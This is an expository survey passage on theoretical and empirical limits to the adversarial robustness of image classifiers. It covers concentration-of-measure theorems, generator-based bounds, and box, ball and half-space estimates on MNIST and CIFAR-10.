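Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before classifying, for example by compressing the image. Shafahi and colleagues think this could help if it reduces accuracy only slightly and does not raise the peak density much. Adversarial examples might also exist but take too much computation to find, which would protect a classifier in practice but would not affect the theorem.

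### Enlarged digits

Many researchers believed that high-dimensional images are harder to defend, partly because classifiers for large photographs are easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST digits. The cube theorem seems to support this, but only if the peak density stays about the same as the dimension grows. Shafahi and colleagues tested the idea with an artificial dataset whose peak density changes with the dimension. They enlarged each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 4, a digit has 112 × 112 pixels, or 12,544 dimensions instead of 784.

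They proved that enlarging the digits multiplies the limit on robustness by b. If every classifier for ordinary MNIST has adversarial examples within ε for at least a share p of some class, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share, and the reverse also holds. Enlarging a digit also multiplies its ℓ2 length by b, so the limit stays the same relative to the image.

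The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. It labels a small digit with a large-digit classifier by enlarging the digit first. A change of length ε that fools this combined system becomes a change of length bε that fools the large-digit classifier. In the other direction, the proof averages each block of the large image down to one pixel, which turns a change of length bε into one of length at most ε.

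Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did not follow this rule, and those for larger digits were much easier to attack. Since the theorem rules out a worse limit for larger digits, Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the training. They then used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images produced during training. The distance needed to fool these classifiers roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. The classifiers also went from highly robust to highly vulnerable over a narrow range of budgets, as the cube theorem predicts for a classifier at the limit.

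Shafahi and colleagues suspected from these two patterns that the adversarially trained classifiers were close to the best possible robustness. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because fooling a system that averages each block and then applies any fixed MNIST classifier takes perturbations exactly b times as long as fooling the classifier alone, whether that classifier is good or bad. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also consider the experiment inconclusive, mainly because copying pixels is a simple way to raise the dimension. The experiment does establish that high dimension alone need not worsen the limit.

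Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 dimensions). Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers think this is because neighbouring pixels are less alike in photographs than in enlarged digits, which makes CIFAR-10 classes more spread out and lowers their peak density. They concluded that image complexity matters more than dimension, and that at least part of the difference exists because the highest achievable robustness is lower for CIFAR-10.

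This comparison measures only trained classifiers, not the limits or the peak densities. CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn, which could produce the same difference even if the limits were equal. In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019) used image generators to estimate image densities. They found some support for the link with complexity, since simple images had the highest densities. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 gave MNIST images of the digit 1 a higher density than most CIFAR-10 photographs.

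The same result suggests that the peak density can misrepresent a whole class. U is the highest density anywhere in the class, so a few very plain images could make it enormous even if most of the class is widely spread. The estimates by Krusinga and colleagues also cannot be used as U in the cube theorem, because they measure density along the generator's low-dimensional surface.

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, how large a change the attacker can make, and the norm used to measure that change. They added that nobody can calculate the limit for a particular dataset, because nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. But they suspected that the limits for complex images are worse than people expect.

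### Images made from random noise

One way to avoid the unknown distribution is to replace it with a known one that produces similar images. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that images come from a generator, a function g that turns a latent vector z into an image. The latent vector is a list of d random numbers drawn independently from the standard bell curve. Researchers build such generators by training neural networks, often as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

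Any classifier for the images also assigns labels to the latent vectors, because each latent vector z produces an image g(z) that has a label. The latent vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian inequality applies to the resulting classes. If no class has more than half the probability, then for each class the others together have at least half, so most latent vectors are a short distance from one that produces a different label.

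The remaining step is to translate this distance into a change in the image. Suppose that the generator is smooth, in the sense that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. The share of images within distance η of another generated image with a different label is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this share is 83 per cent. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, that length is about √d, so a change of 2L is small compared with that length when d is large and L is much smaller than √d. The general theorem replaces Lt with any increasing function of t, which can allow for sudden jumps between images.

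The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it covers perfect classifiers, as Shafahi's does. The limit is stricter with more classes. For ten equally likely classes, a more exact version of the formula shows that at least a quarter of latent vectors lie within 0.16 of one that the classifier labels differently. When d is 100, a typical latent vector has a length of about 10, so 0.16 is about 1.6 per cent of its length.

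For two equal classes, a flat boundary in the latent space is the most robust. Fawzi and colleagues contrast it with a checkerboard, in which the label alternates between neighbouring unit cubes. In 100 dimensions, a latent move of 0.05 can change the label of only 4 per cent of points with the flat boundary, but at least 99 per cent with the checkerboard. A boundary that is flat in the latent space may be highly curved in image space.

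The theorem considers only attacks that end on another image the generator could produce. An ordinary attacker can also add patterns that the generator never would, so ordinary robustness cannot be higher. Fawzi and colleagues proved that any classifier can be modified, without changing its labels on generated images, so that it is at least half as robust to ordinary attacks as the original was to attacks within the generator's range. The modified classifier replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can produce and then classifies that image. If an attacker moves a generated image by some distance, the nearest generated image to the result is at most twice that distance from the original, which gives the factor of one half.

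They tested the limits on two datasets with a GAN that used 100 latent dimensions. The Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) contains colour photographs of house numbers, and the other dataset was CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they measured the change needed to alter the label of the most vulnerable quarter of images, as a percentage of the typical length of an image:

| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
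| Theoretical limit for any classifier | 36 | 10 |
| Best trained classifier, attacks within the generator's range | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| Best trained classifier, ordinary attacks | 1.4 | 0.20 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier was adversarially trained, and a typical ordinary classifier was about ten times more vulnerable to ordinary attacks. The limit was still 50 times higher than the best classifier's robustness. It is also large in absolute terms. Changing an image by 10 per cent of its length could mean making every value a tenth larger, which is more than the usual perturbation budgets allow.

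Part of the gap may come from converting latent distances into image distances. The theorem assumes that the generator stretches distances by nearly its maximum amount in whatever direction the attacker needs, which makes the limit too high. In the latent space, where no conversion is needed, the limit was 1.6 per cent for both SVHN and CIFAR-10. The trained classifiers reached 0.61 to 0.66 per cent on SVHN, within a factor of three of the limit, and 0.25 to 0.36 per cent on CIFAR-10, within a factor of seven.

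An error in the opposite direction is also possible. To estimate how much the generator stretches distances, Fawzi and colleagues drew 100 latent vectors and searched near each one for the point whose image differed most. The search could miss the largest difference, making the generator seem smoother and the limit more severe than they are.

### In-between images

A single smooth generator must produce some images that are hard to label, because the image changes gradually as z moves from a latent vector that produces a cat to one that produces a ship. Real data may not contain such images. An anonymous reviewer raised this objection in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018). In the reviewer's example, the midpoint between the latent vectors for two real people gives a plausible face that a classifier could easily assign to either person. The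 generator produces many such faces, but nobody in the real data has them.

If the reviewer is right, the theorem is mostly about how often a generator produces ambiguous images, which is a different problem from why small changes to clear images affect neural networks. The reviewer still considered the paper a significant contribution.

Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people can resist small changes to images, a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions cannot be a correct model of natural images. The images from such a generator would have small adversarial examples for every classifier, including human vision. They mention generators with a separate function for each class as one way to avoid this.

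Fawzi and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for a generator that only approximates the real distribution. Let δ be the average distance generated images would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. The average distance from a real image to the nearest image with a different label is then at most the generator's limit plus δ. The result would carry over to real images if δ were small compared with the limit, but they did not estimate δ for either dataset.

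### A separate generator for each class

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to conditional generators, which Fawzi and colleagues had mentioned. A conditional generator has a separate function for each class, so its cat images need not blend into its ship images. Without that blending, a perfect classifier may have no adversarial examples, so Zhang and colleagues had to return to the error-region definition and assume that the classifier makes some errors.

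Their argument applies the Gaussian inequality within each class. The errors on generated cats correspond to a region of the latent vectors for cats, and that region expands at least as fast as a half-space. If a classifier errs on at least a share α of every class, its robustness is at most

1 + δ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

Here L is the largest Lipschitz constant among the classes. The Lipschitz bound needs to hold only for short moves, and δ is now the small probability that it fails.

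The researchers trained a conditional generator on MNIST and used an existing one for ImageNet, keeping ten classes and reducing the images to 32 × 32 pixels. To estimate L, they drew 1,000 latent vectors, compared the image from each with the images from 2,000 random points nearby, and recorded the largest ratio of image distance to latent distance. For the digit 4, for example, the estimate was 10.3, so an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 3 corresponds to a latent move of only about 0.3, which expands the error region very little.

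They then trained classifiers on the generated images, using several methods designed for robustness, and attacked them. They set α at 1.5 per cent for the digits and 15 per cent for the photographs, close to the error rates of the best of these classifiers:

| Generated data | ℓ2 budget | Limit on robustness (per cent) | Best robust accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2 | 94.8 |
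| MNIST | 2 | 97.8 | 83.5 |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 1 | 83.5 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 2 | 81.8 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3 | 80.0 | 27.8 |

Each limit is below 100 per cent mostly because the calculation assumes some errors from the start. With no attacker, the limits would be 98.5 and 85 per cent. A budget of 3 lowers them by only 1.3 and 5 percentage points, while the trained classifiers' robust accuracy is about 40 and 56 points below their accuracy on unchanged images.

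Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of L are too low, because testing random neighbours rarely finds the direction in which a generator stretches distances most. A higher L would reduce the latent move and raise the limits slightly, which would widen the gap. The accuracies may also be too high, because a stronger attack might have found more errors, and lower accuracies would widen the gap further.

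A high upper limit does not establish that robust classifiers exist, since a sharper theorem might lower it. To see whether classifiers could approach the limit, Zhang and colleagues attacked the same classifiers using only images that the generator can produce. The classifiers were much more robust to these attacks than to unrestricted ones, and on the photographs they came close to the theoretical limit. Correcting all of a classifier's errors on images that the generator cannot produce would make it as robust to every attack as it was to the restricted ones. Some classifier could therefore come close to the limit, provided that the attacks found most of the errors within their reach. They may not have, because searching the latent space for a nearby error is a difficult optimisation problem.

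Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary generator on all ten digits and estimated an L of 27, compared with the estimates above of about 8 to 10 for separate digits. They report that Fawzi's theorem then gives no limit for budgets below 3. This is true of the theorem's simplified formulas, but the more exact version for ten equal classes would still put about 18 per cent of generated digits within 3 of a different label. The limits for the same kind of digits therefore differ noticeably depending on whether the generator can blend one digit into another.

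Zhang and colleagues concluded that the claims of inevitability do not apply to real image distributions. Their results support this for the images their generators produce, but Prescott and colleagues point out that these images may follow a different distribution from real ones. This difference could raise or lower the limit. A generator that adds ambiguous images brings the classes closer together than they are, while one that leaves out unusual images may make each class look more compact.

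## The first measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with boxes and balls

Images from a generator may differ from real ones, so the direct way to test for concentration is to look for slowly expanding regions among real images. Gilmer and colleagues made the first attempt, on MNIST, by looking for a region that holds 1 per cent of the digits but is as far as possible from a typical digit.

The researchers could not use 1 per cent of the images as the region. A new digit almost never matches an old one exactly, so a finite list of images has practically no probability under the distribution that produced it. They tried half-spaces instead, because the best regions on a sphere are caps, and a half-space cuts a cap from a sphere.

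MNIST digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues aligned the half-space with the direction in which the training digits vary most, and moved its boundary until 1 per cent of them lay beyond it. The region also held 1 per cent of the test digits, and the average ℓ2 distance to it was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network that mislabelled 0.7 per cent of digits, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. When the half-space was instead aligned with a direction of low variation, the average distance to it was 0.084, even though it held just 0.01 per cent of the digits.

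This one region rules out any theorem that says every region containing 1 per cent of MNIST is, on average, less than 6.59 from the digits. It does not give the concentration function h, which depends on how many images lie within a fixed distance of a region. Gilmer and colleagues also tried only one shape and one norm. Mahloujifar and colleagues introduced a more general method in a 2019 paper.

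### Searching a simple family of sets

It is hard to calculate h for real images because its definition uses the probabilities of sets under the distribution μ, and researchers have only a sample of images from μ. The definition also takes the smallest expansion over all possible sets, and nobody can search them all.

An unrestricted search for error regions on a sample would give a meaningless answer. Suppose the sample is 10,000 points from the standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, and the error region consists of 100 of those points. Two random points are about 40 apart, so expanding the region by 4.65 adds no other point from the sample. The data look robust, although under the true distribution, any region with 1 per cent of the probability covers at least 99 per cent after the same expansion.

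Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this by searching only a family of simple sets. A family is simple enough if, in a sample of reasonable size, the share of images in each set is close to that set's true probability, for all the sets at once. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible combination. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both, only one or neither of two points, but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

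Write h(μ, α, ε, G) for the smallest expansion among the sets in a family G, and μ̂ for the sample. If the sample shares are within δ of the true probabilities, both for the sets in G and for their ε-expansions, then

h(μ, α − δ, ε, G) − δ ≤ h(μ̂, α, ε, G) ≤ h(μ, α + δ, ε, G) + δ

The left side follows from the set that expands least on the sample. This set contains at least a fraction α of the sample, so its true probability is at least α − δ, and the true probability of its expansion is at most δ above the expansion's share of the sample. The right side follows in the same way from the set that expands least under the true distribution.

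The expansions need a separate condition because a simple family of sets can have complicated expansions. Take k images that are all more than 2ε apart. For each combination of these images, build a set by placing one dot within ε of each image in the combination, without reusing a dot from any other set. To pick out every combination of two points, the family would need one set containing both points and another containing only one of them. No two of its sets overlap, so it cannot do this, and its VC dimension is 1. But among the k images, the ε-expansion of each set contains exactly those in its combination, so the expansions can pick out every combination of all k.

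Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, used a family of this kind with VC dimension 1. They proved that no method that must choose a classifier from this family can learn to be robust, however many examples it has. The effect of expansion depends on the family. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, proved that an attacker can raise or lower the VC dimension, but leaves it unchanged for half-spaces.

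Mahloujifar and colleagues knew of no suitable limit on how complicated the expansions are for neural networks and decision trees. They tried regions defined by a neural network anyway, and the results were much better on training images than on test images. For their main measurements, they used boxes for the ℓ∞ norm and balls for the ℓ2 norm. Adding every point within ε of a ball in the ℓ2 norm produces a larger ball, and doing the same to a box in the ℓ∞ norm produces a larger box. In n dimensions, a family built from T boxes or T balls has a VC dimension of order nT log T, and so do its expansions.

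A family with few boxes may not contain the set that expands least, so the smallest expansion within the family can be well above h. More boxes allow a better approximation but need more images. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the value measured on the sample converges to h with probability 1 as T grows without limit. The proof assumes that the sample contains at least T⁴ images for each T and that h does not jump at the chosen α.

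The proof allows a sampling error of 1/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. For a sample of m images, the probability of a larger error is at most about

8 · exp(nT log T log m − m/(128T²))

When m is T⁴, the second term is T²/128, which eventually outgrows the first. Since many boxes together can approximate any region, the smallest expansion in the family also approaches h.

The theorem describes only the limit, and the formula in its proof is far too loose to be useful at practical sample sizes. MNIST has 70,000 images, but for ten boxes in its 784 dimensions and an error of 0.05, the corresponding formula gives no guarantee until the sample contains about 22 billion.

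### Boxes around the densest images

Even with a fixed number of boxes, finding the best arrangement is a hard combinatorial problem, so Mahloujifar and colleagues used a heuristic. They reasoned that images form dense clusters. An error region that touches a cluster would quickly cover it when expanded, so the errors should be at least ε away from all of the clusters. Their ℓ∞ algorithm works as follows:

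1. Measure how far each training image is from its 50th nearest neighbour, by adding up the absolute differences in all pixel values. Rank the images from the smallest distance to the largest, which puts those in dense areas first.
2. Take the densest share q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups points around T centres.
3. Draw the smallest box around each cluster that is centred on the cluster's centre.
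4. Move every side of each box outward by ε. The error region is everything outside these enlarged boxes.
5. Count the images outside the enlarged boxes, which gives the risk, and those outside the original boxes, which gives the adversarial risk.
6. If the risk is at least α, raise q so that the boxes cover more images. Otherwise lower it. Repeat steps 2 to 5, narrowing the range of q by half each time until it is no wider than 0.005, and keep the region with the lowest adversarial risk among those with enough risk.

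Step 5 works because an image inside an original box has to move by at least ε to leave the enlarged one. If boxes overlap, some images counted as vulnerable may be safe, so the count can only overstate the expansion.

For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the best result came from dividing the densest 73 per cent of images into 40 clusters. The boxes around these clusters also contained other images, so they held about 86 per cent of the training images before they were enlarged and about 94 per cent afterwards. The search took a little over three hours on a server with 32 processors, including 76 minutes to find the nearest neighbours.

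Because k-means can settle on a poor clustering, the researchers ran the algorithm ten times from random starting points. The averages were as follows, in per cent:

| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Error region, test images | Expansion, training images | Expansion, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5 | 1.23 | 3.65 | 3.64 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 10 | 1.11 | 5.76 | 5.89 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10 | 1.15 | 7.34 | 7.24 |
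| MNIST | 0.4 | 10 | 1.21 | 9.89 | 9.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10 | 5.72 | 7.29 | 8.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 20 | 6.05 | 11.43 | 13.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40 | 5.94 | 13.69 | 18.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 75 | 5.28 | 19.77 | 28.83 |

At the usual perturbation budgets, a region containing 1.15 per cent of MNIST grows to contain 7.24 per cent, and one containing 5.94 per cent of CIFAR-10 grows to contain 18.13 per cent. If the distributions were highly concentrated, both regions would grow to cover almost all of the data. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison had an adversarial risk of about 53 per cent, though its ordinary risk was also higher than 5.94 per cent.

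The results were similar for two other datasets. In Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, a region with 6.13 per cent of the test images grew to 18.87 per cent at a budget of 0.3. In SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers, a region with 8.55 per cent grew to 13.82 per cent at a budget of 0.03.

The MNIST figures are the least surprising. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Mahloujifar and colleagues pointed out that a classifier can defeat most small ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST by first rounding every pixel to black or white. Most pixels are already so close to one or the other that a change of 0.3 does not move them past the midpoint. The reviewer therefore did not expect any meaningful limit on robustness for MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm.

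The CIFAR-10 rows also show overfitting. With 10 boxes, the expansion was less than one percentage point larger on test images than on training images, but with 75 boxes the difference was nine points. At 8/255, the clusters averaged about 900 images, and in each of the 3,072 dimensions the most extreme image in a cluster determined the width of its box. A new image that exceeds just one of those widths is outside the box. Beyond a certain number, adding boxes therefore improved the fit to the training images but made the test results worse. The best number was 10 for MNIST at 0.3 and 40 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under the schedule in the convergence theorem, 40 boxes would require about 2.6 million images.

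### Balls for Euclidean distance

For the ℓ2 norm, Mahloujifar and colleagues define the error region as the inside of a union of T balls, rather than the outside. The algorithm places the balls one at a time, trying every training image as a centre with a range of radii. For each candidate ball, it counts how many images the ball would newly cover, and how many it would newly cover if its radius grew by ε. It keeps the ball with the smallest difference between the two counts.

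The range of radii ensures that the balls eventually cover a share α of the images. For example, with 60,000 images, an α of 1 per cent and 20 balls, the region must contain at least 600 images, so the first ball has to cover between 30 and 600. The algorithm makes the best immediate choice at each step, so an early ball may prevent a better arrangement later. Its running time grows with the square of the number of images.

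Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the balls with the half-spaces that Gilmer and colleagues had used. They obtained the ℓ2 budgets by multiplying ℓ∞ budgets by √(n/π), so 0.98 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 8/255. The table gives the share of test images in each region before and after expansion, in per cent:

| Data | ℓ2 budget | Balls | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.07 → 2.19 | 1.18 → 3.92 |
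| MNIST | 3.16 | 1.02 → 4.15 | 1.18 → 9.73 |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.07 → 10.09 | 1.18 → 23.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 5.16 → 5.53 | 5.27 → 5.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 5.14 → 5.83 | 5.27 → 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 5.12 → 6.56 | 5.27 → 6.47 |

On MNIST, the expanded balls contained about half as many images as the expanded half-spaces. On CIFAR-10, the two shapes did about equally well, and both regions hardly grew. At a budget of 0.49, the balls gained only 0.69 percentage points. If the pixel values were independent Gaussians, as considered earlier, any region of that size would grow to more than 60 per cent.

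### Which way the estimates err

Since h is the smallest expansion over all sets, the expansion of any particular set is an upper bound on h, and so gives a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the expansion of the box region is about 18 per cent, so h is at most about 18 per cent and the limit on robustness is at least about 82 per cent for a classifier with 5.94 per cent risk. A better search might find a region that expands less, which would raise this lower bound.

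The 28.83 per cent measured on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 establishes that the limit on robustness is at least 71 per cent, and gives no reason to think that a classifier could not do better. A NeurIPS reviewer of Mahloujifar and colleagues misread it as proof that robustness cannot exceed 71 per cent, and called the result remarkable.

Another reviewer observed that this upper bound does not depend on the convergence theorem. Researchers can use any method to find a region, as long as they then measure the region and its expansion on images not used in the search. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a share near 18 per cent is only about 0.4 percentage points. The authors agreed, but replied that the theory had helped them choose a family of sets that would not overfit badly. They picked the number of boxes by comparing results on the test images, which makes the reported expansions too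 small, though probably only slightly, since they chose among a modest number of regions.

A low measurement is therefore good evidence that the data are not very concentrated, but a high one could just mean that the search failed. Prescott and colleagues divide the possible error into three parts. The family may not contain the best set, the sample may misrepresent the distribution, and the algorithm, they note, is not guaranteed to find the best set in the family.

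They also tested the box algorithm on 30,000 points from the standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, for which the exact answer is known. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the region with 5 per cent of the probability that expands least grows to about 26 per cent. The region the algorithm found held 6 per cent and grew to 90 per cent. For regions with half the probability, the true answer was 84 per cent, but every region the algorithm found expanded to cover all the points.

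Boxes are a poor shape for this distribution. A point falls outside a box if just one of its 784 coordinates is too large, so a cube around the origin has to reach about 4 standard deviations to contain 95 per cent of the points. A cube that reaches only 3 standard deviations contains about 11 per cent. If the errors lie outside the larger cube, expanding them by 1 covers everything outside the smaller cube, or about 89 per cent of the points, which is close to the algorithm's result.

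Boxes also gave higher values than necessary for photographs, since Prescott and colleagues later found a region of CIFAR-10 that grows to only about 6 per cent when expanded by 8/255. All these datasets contain small images, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the measurements do not establish how concentration changes when the same pictures have more pixels.

### Whether anyone could train such a classifier

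Each region corresponds to a classifier that errs only inside it. But Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that finding this classifier with a learning algorithm may be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet. The measurements are evidence against one version of the first explanation, in which concentration rules out robust classifiers, but they are not evidence for or against the other three.

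Bubeck and colleagues argue that lack of data is an unlikely explanation. Suppose at least one classifier on a list of N candidates is robust. A learner could test every candidate against every allowed change to every training image and keep the one that fails least often. The number of images it needs grows only with the logarithm of N, so even if the list is exponentially long in the number of pixels, that number grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. But checking a list that long would take an impossibly long time.

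Two papers from 2026 reach a stronger conclusion about data. Idealised adversarial training picks, from a family of classifiers, the one that makes the fewest errors on attacked training images. That classifier may still be vulnerable near new images, as the example with the dots illustrates. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, instead trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Each may have a weak spot near a new image, but the weak spots are usually in different places. An attacker needs a single change that fools at least half of the classifiers, and such changes are rare. If some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed is proportional to the family's VC dimension.

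In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved a similar result with a different voting scheme and extended it to families with no perfectly robust member. Whatever changes the attacker may make, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, in the worst case over data distributions.

Computation remains an obstacle, since Montasser also proved that for some families of classifiers the number of rounds of robust training must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, even with unlimited data. And these guarantees compare the learner with the best classifier in a chosen family, while the concentration measurements give no reason to think that any manageable family contains the classifier that errs only outside the boxes.

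For some artificial tasks, a robust classifier exists but learning it is infeasible. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, describe one where each input is a string of bits and the first bit gives the label. The remaining bits are truly random in one class and come from a pseudorandom generator in the other, so they look random to anyone without a secret key. An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit. If an attacker can overwrite that bit, a robust classifier has to tell random strings from pseudorandom ones. This is easy with the key, so a robust classifier exists, but no fast algorithm can learn it from examples.

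The classifier in that example resists changes to only a few bits. Degwekar and colleagues used error-correcting codes to construct another task, in which a fast classifier can resist changes to an eighth of the bits, but learning any useful robust classifier is still infeasible. This result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also constructed tasks in which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to use.

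They doubt that recognising images is hard in this way. They proved that if a task has a fast robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, the task could be used to build a one-way function, a basic ingredient of cryptography. They would be very surprised if ordinary pictures could be used for that. They optimistically suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, a fast algorithm can find it, but researchers have not yet discovered that algorithm. However, the proof covers only an extreme kind of difficulty, in which one fast attacker can make every classifier that a fast algorithm could learn do no better than guessing. It does not rule out a milder difficulty, in which fast training produces classifiers that are fairly robust but remain well below the limit.

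## Tighter measurements with half-spaces

The box method's estimate was far too high on Gaussian data, so its estimates for photographs could have been too high as well. Prescott and colleagues kept the sample-based framework but searched half-spaces instead of boxes. On CIFAR-10, they found a region containing 5.22 per cent of the images that grows to only 6.28 per cent when expanded by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best box region grows to 18.13 per cent.

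The choice of half-spaces comes from a new version of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The original inequality applies only to the ℓ2 norm and to Gaussians whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance. These limits matter for images because neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and most work on adversarial examples uses the ℓ∞ norm.

### Correlated Gaussian data and other norms

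The new version covers every ℓp norm with p of at least 2. To find the ℓp norm of a change, one raises the size of each coordinate's change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the ℓp norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm.

The data can follow any Gaussian distribution in which no coordinate is an exact combination of the others. Let Σ be its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Let Σ^(1/2) be the square root of Σ, the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. Prescott and colleagues proved that

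h(μ, α, ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε / ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ)

where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the ℓp norm of a vector.

The proof begins with standard Gaussian data. When p is at least 2, the ℓp norm of a change is never greater than its ℓ2 norm, so an attacker with an ℓp limit of ε can make every change that an ℓ2 limit of ε allows. The ℓp expansion of a set is therefore at least as probable as its ℓ2 expansion, and the original inequality still holds.

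For correlated data, each point in the proof is the mean plus Σ^(1/2)u, where u is a standard Gaussian point. If u moves by a distance t, the data point moves by at most t times the matrix norm ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ. So u can move by at least ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ before the data point exceeds its budget of ε. Fawzi and colleagues used the same reasoning for image generators, with a Lipschitz constant in place of the matrix norm.

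In two cases a half-space attains the bound, so the formula gives h exactly. For standard Gaussian data and p above 2, the best half-space depends on a single coordinate. For correlated data and the ℓ2 norm, the best half-space has a boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most. Gilmer and colleagues had used that direction for MNIST.

For a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, h is the same for an ℓ∞ budget of 1 as for an ℓ2 budget of 1, even though the ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 28. If the error region depends on only one coordinate, being able to change the other 783 does not help the attacker.

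Outside these cases, it is generally hard to tell whether any set attains the bound, and the bound can be far too low. Suppose all n pixel values in an image are nearly identical, each with a standard deviation of σ. They behave like one Gaussian value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift the image by ε/σ standard deviations. But the matrix norm is about σ√n, so the theorem's bound allows for a shift of only ε/(σ√n). In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that is too small by a factor of about 55. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing which sets to search than for calculating a limit for images.

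### How far a half-space expands

A half-space is the set of images x for which

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≤ 0

Here the weights w have an ℓ2 norm of 1, and b sets the position of the boundary. The ℓp distance from an image outside the half-space to the half-space is

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b) / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For the ℓ2 norm, q is also 2, and the denominator is 1. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1, and the denominator is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This is because the attacker can lower the weighted sum by at most ε‖w‖₁, by changing every pixel value by the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative.

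The expansion of a half-space is therefore another half-space, with its boundary moved by ε‖w‖_q. Researchers can count exactly how many images the expansion contains, whereas with overlapping boxes the count could be too high.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance the boundary moves depends heavily on the direction of w, because ‖w‖₁ ranges from 1, when only one pixel value has weight, to √n (about 55 for CIFAR-10), when all have equal weight. A good half-space has a small ‖w‖_q and a weighted sum that varies a lot from image to image, so that few images lie in the strip the expansion adds.

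Half-spaces also require less data than boxes. Half-spaces in n dimensions have a VC dimension of n + 1, and so do their expansions, since expanding a half-space gives another half-space. A sample of order n log n / δ² is enough to estimate the smallest expansion among half-spaces to within δ. A family built from T boxes or balls requires a sample about T log T times as large.

These guarantees still require far more images than real datasets contain. For MNIST and an error of 0.05, the formula in the proof requires at least about 190 million images, compared with about 22 billion for ten boxes. The reported figures therefore rest on measurements of held-out images, as they do for the boxes.

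### Searching between two directions

The two exact Gaussian cases suggest where to look for a good direction w. One favours the direction in which the data vary most, and the other favours a single coordinate. The algorithm tries directions between these extremes:

1. Find the principal components of the training images. The first is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.
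2. Take one component and raise the size of each entry to a power s, keeping its sign. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as w.
3. Set b so that the half-space contains a share α of the training images.
4. Count the training images in its ε-expansion.
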